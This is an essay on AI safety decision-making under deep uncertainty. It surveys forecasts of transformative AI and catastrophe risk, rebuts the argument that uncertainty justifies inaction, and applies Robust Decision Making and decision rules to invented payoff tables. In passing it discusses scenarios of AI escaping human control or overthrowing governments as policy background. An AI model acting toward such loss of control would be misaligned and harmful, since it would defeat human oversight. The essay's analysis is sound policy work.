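# Which AI safety actions keep their value whether transformative AI saves or endangers us

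## What would it mean for a safety action to pay off in both cases?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition covers any kind of machine that has such effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. An AGI in wide use would very probably be transformative, but one that never left the laboratory might not be.

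The hopes and fears about AI rest on the same abilities. A model good enough at biology to design a drug is also partway to designing a pathogen, and an AI agent that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or help a thief exploit them first. Other dangers don't depend on anyone meaning harm. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI could help bring about "a dramatically better future" but might also improve so fast that people could no longer understand or control it. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that most people underestimate both how radical the benefits could be and how bad the risks could be. Amodei's company sells AI, and he concedes in the essay that AI companies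 can sound like propagandists when they promote its benefits.

There are two cases to plan for, a good one in which transformative AI brings very large benefits and a bad one in which it brings catastrophe. The future may well contain some of each, but the two extremes are enough to test a plan. A safety action is any step meant to make harm from AI less likely or less severe, such as a test on a new model, a law, better security at a data centre or a research grant. If a step is worth taking in both cases, people can take it without first settling which case is coming.

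### When it might come

People who follow AI closely disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts some of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) says that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown. It defines that milestone as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

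Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%. They were right to change their minds given this evidence, but their forecasts 

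could change again after shifting this much in one quarter.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He explained why in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which the podcaster Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The 2040 and 2027 dates refer to different milestones, and AI could take over AI research well before it could do every job, so the thirteen years between them overstate the disagreement. The two differ less on a question they both answered. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI speeding up its own improvement) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference, and that at either figure the world needs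 a plan that makes sense.

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues point to a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answers by another ten to fifteen years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared recent predictions with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the least accurate. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

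### Whether the result would be good

Someone can be sure that transformative AI is close without knowing whether it will be good for people. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, treats these as separate questions. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks that no single current approach to controlling it has better than even odds of working. Besides dates, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well AIs would treat humans they far outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

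The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves, is a good source of numbers on the bad case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The organisers asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

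| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tenth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits. Its forecasts for a world of rapid progress include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Together, the two waves make it harder to sort forecasters into optimists and pessimists, because the panel expects the same rapid progress to bring both large gains in health and about five times the risk of mass death. Both optimistic and pessimistic panellists wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

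Other estimates are far from the panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the experts' overall figure of 2% by 2050 with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If that wording is right, the gap is wider than it looks, because extinction is much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Researchers disagree nearly as much among themselves. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 of them gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, figures repeated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

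AI models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 language models' answers to the survey's question. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much the same text and their answers are far from independent.

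None of these numbers is enough to decide what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

### Scenarios, actions and payoffs

In decision theory, a scenario is a way the world might turn out that the decision-maker can't choose, and an action is something they can choose. The payoff is how well an action turns out in a given scenario, by some stated measure of what matters, after subtracting the resources it uses. If the decision-maker had trustworthy probabilities for the scenarios, they could weight each payoff by its probability and choose the action with the best average. Life insurers do roughly this with tables of death rates.

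No such tables exist for AI. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes, and all three are in dispute for AI. The forecasts above show the dispute over probabilities. On the causal model, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AIs with a fixed stock of computing power could make AI research many orders of magnitude more efficient, with each gain helping to produce the next, before the process fizzles out. Nobody has yet observed the outcome. Reasonable people will also disagree about the value of a future with health and wealth but no more happiness.

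Waiting for agreement carries its own risk. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that by the time people properly understand AI systems' capabilities and their consequences, effective intervention may no longer be possible. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures help most early on, when officials know least. More data may not bring agreement soon either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timelines and risk. They recommend preparing for forecasts that are plausible and serious without first agreeing how likely each is, as defence planners do with contingencies.

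### Three classes of action

Suppose a household in October does not know whether the winter will be mild or hard. It can put draught strips on the windows for £20, which will save £30 of heating in a mild winter and £100 in a hard one. It can buy a spare heater for £40, which will go unused in a mild winter but will prevent £600 of damage from burst pipes when the boiler fails in a hard one. Or it can buy the whole winter's oil now at a fixed price, which will save £200 if cold weather raises prices and lose £200 if mild weather lowers them. The payoffs below compare each choice with doing nothing.

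| Action | Mild winter | Hard winter | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draught strips | +£10 | +£80 | Gain in both cases |
| Spare heater | −£40 | +£560 | Insurance |
| Fixed-price oil | −£200 | +£200 | One-sided bet |

A gain in both cases leaves people better off in either scenario, after subtracting the cost of the action. Insurance loses a little in one case and gains much in the other. A one-sided bet gains in one case and loses a comparable amount in the other. The strips are a gain in both cases, so the household can buy them without a forecast. The heater is insurance, so the household needs at least a rough idea of how likely a hard winter is, or a decision rule that works without one. The oil is a one-sided bet, and a household with no more reason to expect a hard winter than a mild one has no basis for deciding whether to buy it. The argument that ignorance about AI justifies doing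 nothing relies on treating every action as a one-sided bet.

Which class an action falls into depends on its price. If the strips cost £40, they would lose £10 in a mild winter and become a form of insurance. An AI measure therefore gains in both cases only if the worse of its two payoffs is still a gain. For a safety measure, the worse payoff will usually come in the good case, where the danger never arrives but people still live with the measure's downsides. Those can go far beyond money. If a rule delays a cure by a year, they include the deaths the cure would have prevented in that year.

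### Robust across what, compared with what?

A robust action does acceptably well across a stated set of scenarios, by a stated measure. The word means very little without the list of scenarios. The draught strips are robust across a mild winter and a hard one, but they may not be if the list includes a mild, very wet winter, when sealed windows trap the damp and mould gets into the walls. Robustness also depends on what the action is compared with and whose payoff counts. Strips beat doing nothing, but £20 of loft insulation might beat strips in every kind of winter. If a landlord pays for the strips and a tenant pays for the heating, the landlord loses £20 whatever the weather.

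For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They first assumed business as usual, and judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030. When they assumed what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

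This is real support for acting, with a stated alternative and measure. But the measure is generous, because it counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, whereas the expert panel's figures in the table above count only the death of a tenth of humanity. A programme that only prevented very expensive cyberattacks would score well on this measure and not at all on the panel's. All 24 items are risks, so the ratings cover only the bad case and don't show what the mitigations would cost if AI were going to turn out well.

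Three kinds of action often come up as candidates for paying off in both cases. The first is gathering information, because a good test of a new model lets people release it with more confidence if it is safe and hold it back if it is not. The second is keeping options open. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, which a government can leave unused in the good case. The third is keeping decisions reversible, so that people can pursue the benefits of AI while limiting their losses if they turn out to be wrong.

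## Does not knowing whether AI is good or bad justify doing nothing?

Someone who has no idea whether transformative AI will rescue people or ruin them may see no point in doing anything about it. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody has more reason to expect the good case than the bad case.
2. When people have no more reason to expect one outcome than another, they should consider the two equally likely.
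3. The good case would be about as good as the bad case would be bad.
4. So, on average, transformative AI is worth nothing either way.
5. If AI is worth nothing either way on average, so is any attempt to change how it turns out.
6. Every such attempt costs something.
7. So people should do nothing.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise. The first three premises are doubtful. But even if they are true, the fifth is false, because not knowing how AI will turn out doesn't imply not knowing what an action would do.

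### Radical uncertainty

Nobody had any real idea what changes the printing press would bring when it arrived, and the economist Tyler Cowen thinks the same is true of AI (*There Is No Turning Back on AI*, 2023). He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments for doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, he argues, so stories of destruction are easier to tell, and people who keep telling them talk themselves into pessimism.

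Cowen wants people to "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI rather than do nothing. He also supports research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. He predicts that AI could help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation to slow it down. He makes these forecasts even though he says nobody can predict AI's medium-term effects.

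In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accused Cowen of reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". ("MR" is *Marginal Revolution*, the blog where Cowen's essay first appeared.) This is a fair complaint about Cowen's step from unpredictability to treating extinction as a "distant possibility", but it doesn't fairly summarize the whole essay, which gives other reasons for going ahead.

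Alexander tests that step by imagining that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do. The reply that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so the chance must be low until someone proves otherwise, depends on which past events count as similar. By Alexander's count, people have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. He also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species of early human replaced its predecessor, which suggests about 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about AI, which radical agnosticism rules out.

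A lack of proof doesn't justify doing nothing either. Alexander recalls doctors who told the public not to worry about the new coronavirus because they had found no studies showing that it could spread between people, though they had no evidence that it couldn't.

Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has since been challenging people who worry about AI risk to offer another kind of evidence, namely predictions that someone could invest in. Yglesias answers that the investment advice he has had from these people was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Investment predictions are a poor test of whether the danger is real. People who expect powerful AI would buy the same shares whether they think it will be safe or dangerous, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

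### Unreliable probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more careful case that we don't know the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but deny that anyone has a basis for the probabilities now circulating about AI. Forecasters can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do with accident records, or on a trustworthy model. Scientists have both for asteroid strikes, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Human extinction from AI has no close precedent and no such model, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

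Experts and forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to show up on the chart.

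Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of thousands for a whole career without anyone being able to tell.

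This is as strong a reason to distrust a figure of 0.01% as it is to distrust one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger, such as that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, on the grounds that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate. That may be a good rule for governments, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

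Narayanan and Kapoor, like Cowen, reject doing nothing. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

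### Are two unknown outcomes equally likely?

Even complete ignorance would justify equal odds only if we also accepted the principle of indifference. Under this principle, a person should give mutually exclusive outcomes the same probability if their evidence favours none of them. The principle seems right for a coin toss when someone knows nothing about the coin or the person tossing it.

If we treat every possibility as equally likely, the chance of a bad outcome depends on how we divide up the possibilities, even when our evidence stays the same. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of drawing a book from a shelf when you know only that each cover has a single colour. If the options are red and not red, the chance of red is a half. If they are red, blue, yellow and so on, it is one divided by the number of colours. AI raises the same problem. With only a good case and a bad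 case, each gets 50%. Adding a case in which AI changes society enormously but leaves people about as well off as before lowers the chance of the bad case to a third. Dividing the bad case into an engineered pandemic, a war and a loss of control over AI then raises it to 60%, because three of the five outcomes are now bad.

Alexander identifies one version of this mistake, in which someone lists a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is killing everybody, and concludes that the risk is 1%. But he also recommends assigning a probability of 50% to any statement one is totally uncertain about, and this rule has the same flaw. It would assign 50% each to the good case, the bad case and the case in between, which adds up to 150%.

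Many philosophers have abandoned the principle of indifference because of such examples. Greaves thinks they go too far, since doctors often start from an assumption of this kind when they interpret a medical trial, and few people would refuse treatment because of it. She concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true, although nobody has yet worked out which. This leaves little support for the premise of even odds for AI, but suppose that premise is true anyway.

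### From how AI turns out to what an action does

If AI is worth +100 in the good case and −100 in the bad case, and the two are equally likely, its average value is zero, as the argument requires. A government could buy a safeguard or impose a slowdown, either of which subtracts 1 in both cases. Apart from that, the safeguard leaves the good case unchanged and cuts the loss in the bad case from 100 to 80, while the slowdown takes 20 from the good case and saves 20 in the bad one.

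| Choice | Good case | Bad case | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Safeguard | +99 | −81 | +9 |
| Slowdown | +79 | −81 | −1 |

The safeguard loses 1 in one case and gains 19 in the other. If the two cases are equally likely, it is worth 9 more than doing nothing on average, even though nobody knows any more about AI than before. The argument for doing nothing fails because an action's possible gain and loss can differ in size even when AI is as likely to turn out well as badly.

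The same sum works for other odds. Let *p* be the probability of the bad case, *b* what the action saves there, *h* what it takes from the good case and *c* its cost. Compared with doing nothing, the action gains on average

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* − *c*

which is positive when *p* is greater than (*h* + *c*) / (*b* + *h*). For the safeguard this comes to 1/20, so it pays whenever the bad case is likelier than 5%. For the slowdown it comes to 21/40, or 52.5%.

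AI's own value is the same with or without the action, so the 100s cancel when we compare the two. It therefore doesn't matter whether the good case is exactly as good as the bad case is bad, except that a safeguard may save more if the catastrophe is bigger.

The low threshold also makes the case for the safeguard depend far less on how one counts the possibilities. If only one of nineteen equally likely futures were bad, the safeguard would still be worth buying, and at one in twenty it would break even. The 5% threshold still matters, though. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid, and anyone who trusts that figure should be indifferent to this safeguard and look for a cheaper or more effective one. For the same reason, it matters what Cowen means by a "distant possibility". Alexander asks whether he means 33%,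 5–10% or 1%, and the safeguard is worth buying at 33% but not at 1%.

Most real measures take something from the good case. If the safeguard takes 5, perhaps by keeping some useful products off the market, it is worthwhile only when the bad case is more than 24% likely. If it takes 10, the threshold is about 37%. If an action takes at least as much from the good case as it saves in the bad one, the threshold is always above 50%, because the action also has its own cost.

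A safeguard may also fail. At even odds, this one is worth adopting if it has more than a 10% chance of working and does no harm when it fails. If failure would instead make the catastrophe worse by 20, the safeguard needs more than a 55% chance of working, and a government with no idea whether it will help or backfire should not adopt it. Ignorance about what a safeguard does can therefore count against acting, but a government can know a good deal about what a lock or a test does even if it has no idea how AI will turn out.

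### Effects that nobody can foresee

A defender of the argument might reply that nobody knows a safety measure's overall effect, because most of its consequences lie too far in the future to predict. Philosophers have debated this problem for decades, mostly as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences make it right or wrong.

The best-known version of this argument is in Lenman's *Consequentialism and cluelessness* (2000). In his example, the Allied commanders in 1944 must land at one of two French beaches. One is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing at the first beach will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the second beach, because what they don't know matters so much more. If every choice is like this, the effects we can foresee never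 give us more than an extremely weak reason to choose one option over another.

Greaves shows how ordinary such a choice is. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. The two of you delay a few strangers by some seconds, and they delay others. At least one of these people was going to conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds is enough for a different sperm to reach the egg, so a different person will be born and will affect everyone they meet throughout their life. These effects are far larger than the help you gave the old lady, and they don't fade with time.

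Unforeseeable effects don't cancel out in practice. Suppose an action has 10,000 of them, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The total will typically be about 80 above or below zero, because a sum of random steps tends to move further from zero as steps are added. If the benefit you can foresee is worth 1, the action has only about a 50.4% chance of doing more good than harm.

The unforeseeable effects may be enormous, but they cancel out in expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The foreseeable benefit of 1 remains a reason to help, so simple cluelessness doesn't rule out acting on the effects we can foresee.

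Cowen defended a similar view seventeen years before he wrote about AI, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). Stopping a terrorist from exploding a nuclear bomb in Manhattan would change who is born for the rest of history, and one of those people might be another Hitler. Cowen thinks we should obviously stop the bomber anyway. He also changes Lenman's example slightly, so that the commanders know the first beach would be better in a windstorm and that there is a very small chance of one. They still know almost nothing, but they now have a reason to land on that beach.

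In another of his examples, a million children have smallpox and doctors have two experimental remedies. Each might cure between 300,000 and 600,000 of the children, and one seems slightly more likely to cure more. The doctors should use that one, even if the range widens to between none and all of the children. More uncertainty doesn't make it less important to choose the better remedy.

Cowen concedes that when two options are complex and only roughly equal in value, a small improvement to one may not make it clearly better. If someone discovered another two-minute piano piece by Beethoven, for example, nobody would have to rank him above Mozart as a composer. Cowen therefore gives more weight to large effects and less to small ones. On this view, a measure that would do a great deal to prevent a catastrophe is still worth taking despite uncertainty about the distant future, but a minor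 one, such as adding a page to a company's safety report, may not be.

This reasoning doesn't solve the harder problem that Greaves calls complex cluelessness, in which we have some reason to think an action's indirect effects will be much better than those of the alternative, some reason to think they will be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Saving children from malaria, for example, probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments differ in kind, so they don't cancel out as the two stories about the dictator do. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Yim argues that the line between simple and complex cases doesn't hold and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Burch-Brown is more hopeful. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), she argues on statistical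 grounds that we have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to turn out better. If complex cluelessness does defeat the case for safety measures, it also defeats the case for building AI and the case for leaving it alone, so it can't show that doing nothing is the right choice.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

Doing nothing about AI leaves its development to the people already building it. In the table above, it is the row with a gamble between +100 and −100. Cowen recognizes this. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land safely, and replies that the calm of recent decades is going to end anyway, so "ongoing stasis" isn't an option. He answered "Not much" when a friend asked him in August 2026 what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

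If he is right, a government that rejects a safeguard will get the same AI without the safeguard. Another of his critics agreed that everyone may have to board some plane eventually, and saw this as a reason to work on aircraft safety first.

The argument for doing nothing also applies to the companies that build AI. If transformative AI is worth nothing on average and costs a great deal to build, the same reasoning implies that they should stop building it. Someone who uses the argument against a safety law but not against the next data centre is treating the companies' plans as the default and the law as interference, an assumption that needs its own defence.

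Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a reason to be more wary of licences for AI models than of other measures. They point out that it doesn't apply in the same way to spending more on defences against AI, which restricts nobody. They also count inaction among the policies whose consequences are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction".

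### What the argument does weaken

The argument is much stronger against one-sided bets, like the household's fixed-price oil. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts two such bets in AI policy. Nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a more ordinary technology, nonproliferation would concentrate the market in a few companies and leave many products sharing the same weaknesses. Encouraging companies to release their models openly would spread power more widely, but could let a superintelligence out of anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this tension is unavoidable. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now while preparing to change course, which shows that they don't consider the two kinds of AI equally likely. Someone who did would have no basis for choosing either policy.

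A subsidy that speeds AI up, costs 1, adds 20 to the good case and subtracts 20 from the bad case is worth −1 on average at even odds, the same as the slowdown. It is worth doing only if the bad case is less than 47.5% likely. Symmetric uncertainty therefore gives no more support to Cowen's plunge than to a pause.

People who favour one of these bets can support it with evidence about which future is likelier or about how the bet would turn out in each future. The Free Press summarises a March 2026 column by Cowen as a warning that slowing AI is tempting but America's enemies won't slow down. If this means that a slowdown saves only 10 in the bad case instead of 20, it is worthwhile only if the bad case is more than 70% likely. A slowdown that still saved 20 but lost only 5 in the good case would be worthwhile if the bad case were more than 24% likely. A supporter of slowing down who admits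 having no idea how AI will turn out therefore needs to show that the delay would be short or would leave the medical benefits largely intact.

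## How can one choose when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

If a safeguard is worth its cost only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5%, someone who puts that chance at 20% should buy it and someone who puts it at 1% should not. A government that can't tell which estimate is right still has to decide. It could act on its best guess, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy, but the best action on one guess may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, take this to be the main worry behind methods that look for a robust action instead of the best one.

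Preparing for the most likely danger can also go wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) take this as a warning for AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They add that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. Officials who apply a likelihood cut-off need a trustworthy probability before they can decide which risks to consider.

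### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000. Analysts using this method start with a plan, test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the ones in which it fails. Analysts usually work the other way, predicting the future first and then looking for the plan that suits it best. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the method worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California.

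The work begins with framing, in which the people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. In 2005 the agency had planned to meet growing demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND helped it review the plan in 2007. The managers counted the plan as failing in any future where its cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above their best estimate.

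Analysts then test the options in many possible futures. RAND built a computer model of the region's water supply and tested the plan in 200 simulated futures up to 2030. Each used different assumptions about factors such as the climate and how well the agency would carry out its plan. The plan failed in about 120.

The next step is to find out what the failures have in common. Of the six quantities that RAND varied, only three mattered, and only in combination. For the plan to fail, rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any of these didn't happen, the plan would do reasonably well. The managers therefore needed to decide what to do about this particular kind of dry future, without having to predict the climate.

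To do that, they compared the trade-offs between the plan and six alternatives. One alternative kept all the plan's near-term actions but had the agency check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and take corrective action if the gap grew too large. This alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. Making every proposed improvement immediately removed almost all the failures, but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency revised its plan to include the regular checks, more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Analysts can repeat the whole process with each revised plan until the people involved are satisfied.

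Even customers who doubted climate change came to support the new plan. This is a large part of the method's appeal for AI, since people who disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive might still agree on what to do. But this is RAND's account of its own method, and the 25 failures occurred in a model. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the tools are too new for anyone to have seen their long-run results. Studies so far have looked at how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them.

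The method can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007, before the US Congress renewed a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, it wanted to know whether renewal would cost or save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 quantities over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would cover none, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that assuming almost any other share would have led to the opposite conclusion.

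### Plans with signposts

The water agency's regular checks are a simple version of an adaptive pathway, a plan that sets out what to do now, which signposts to watch, and how to change course if a signpost shows the plan is no longer working. Dutch flood planners use such plans so they don't have to build today for the highest predicted sea level. The benefit comes from option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

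An adaptive plan only helps if the warning comes early enough and someone acts on it. Water shortages usually develop slowly enough for a check every five years. Expectations about AI can change within months, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2026, so a government would need to check far more often and decide beforehand what should trigger action.

### Four rules and one table

Even when people know how each option would turn out in each future, they still need a rule for choosing among the options. Suppose a government can leave AI development unrestrained, let it go ahead while building safety capacity (such as skilled evaluators, secure data centres and emergency plans), or halt it. The invented payoffs below include a case in which AI changes little, so safety capacity wastes money and a halt deprives people of the modest benefits of ordinary AI.

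| Option | Good case | Bad case | AI changes little | Largest regret | Average at even odds of good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained development | +100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Development with safety capacity | +97 | −40 | −3 | 40 | +28.5 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −10 | 100 | 0 |

Expected value is the probability-weighted average payoff. If the good and bad cases are equally likely and nothing else can happen, safety capacity has an expected value of 28.5 and the other two options have an expected value of 0. If all three cases are equally likely, the expected values are 18 for safety capacity, 0 for unrestrained development and about −3 for a halt.

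Under maximin, the government chooses the option whose worst payoff is the least bad. The worst payoff is −100 for unrestrained development, −40 for safety capacity and −10 for a halt, so the government halts. This rule needs no probabilities, but it uses only the worst payoffs, so the government would still halt if the good case were worth a million.

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given case is how much worse it does than the best option available in that case. Safety capacity's largest regret is 40, in the bad case, where a halt is the best option. Its regret is 3 in each of the other cases. Unrestrained development has a regret of 100 in the bad case and a halt has a regret of 100 in the good case, so the government chooses safety capacity.

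Satisficing means deciding what is good enough and accepting any option that meets that standard. In robust satisficing, the government chooses the option that is good enough in the most cases. If it can tolerate a loss of 50, safety capacity and a halt both pass in all three cases. If it can tolerate only 10, a halt is the only option that passes in all three. With a limit of 5, every option passes in two of the three cases.

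The government can also work out which probabilities would justify rejecting safety capacity, an approach RAND used for terrorism insurance. On expected value, unrestrained development does better only if the bad case is less than about 4.8% likely. This holds however likely it is that AI changes little, because safety capacity scores 3 lower than unrestrained development both then and in the good case. If there are only the good and bad cases, a halt does better when the bad case is more than about 71% likely. People whose estimates fall between these two figures can support safety capacity without agreeing on a probability. Amodei's 25% is well inside the range, but the expert panel's overall figure of 2% is below it.

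### Changing the payoffs or the options

If the catastrophe is three times as bad, unrestrained development is worth −300 in the bad case and safety capacity is worth −120. A halt is then the best option by expected value at even odds, by maximin and by minimax regret. So two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about a halt, because one thinks it would mean a terrible decade and the other thinks it would mean extinction.

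The case for a halt also depends on the halt working. If other countries keep developing AI, a halt might be worth −60 in the bad case instead of 0. Safety capacity is then the best choice under the same three rules, even for a government that cares only about the worst case.

Minimax regret tends to favour compromises, even useless ones, which can give strange results. Suppose the safety capacity hardly works and the bad case is still worth −98. It now lowers the value by 3 in two of the cases and raises it by only 2 in the other, so its expected value at even odds is slightly below zero. But its largest regret is 98, while the other options still have a largest regret of 100, so a government using minimax regret would choose it anyway.

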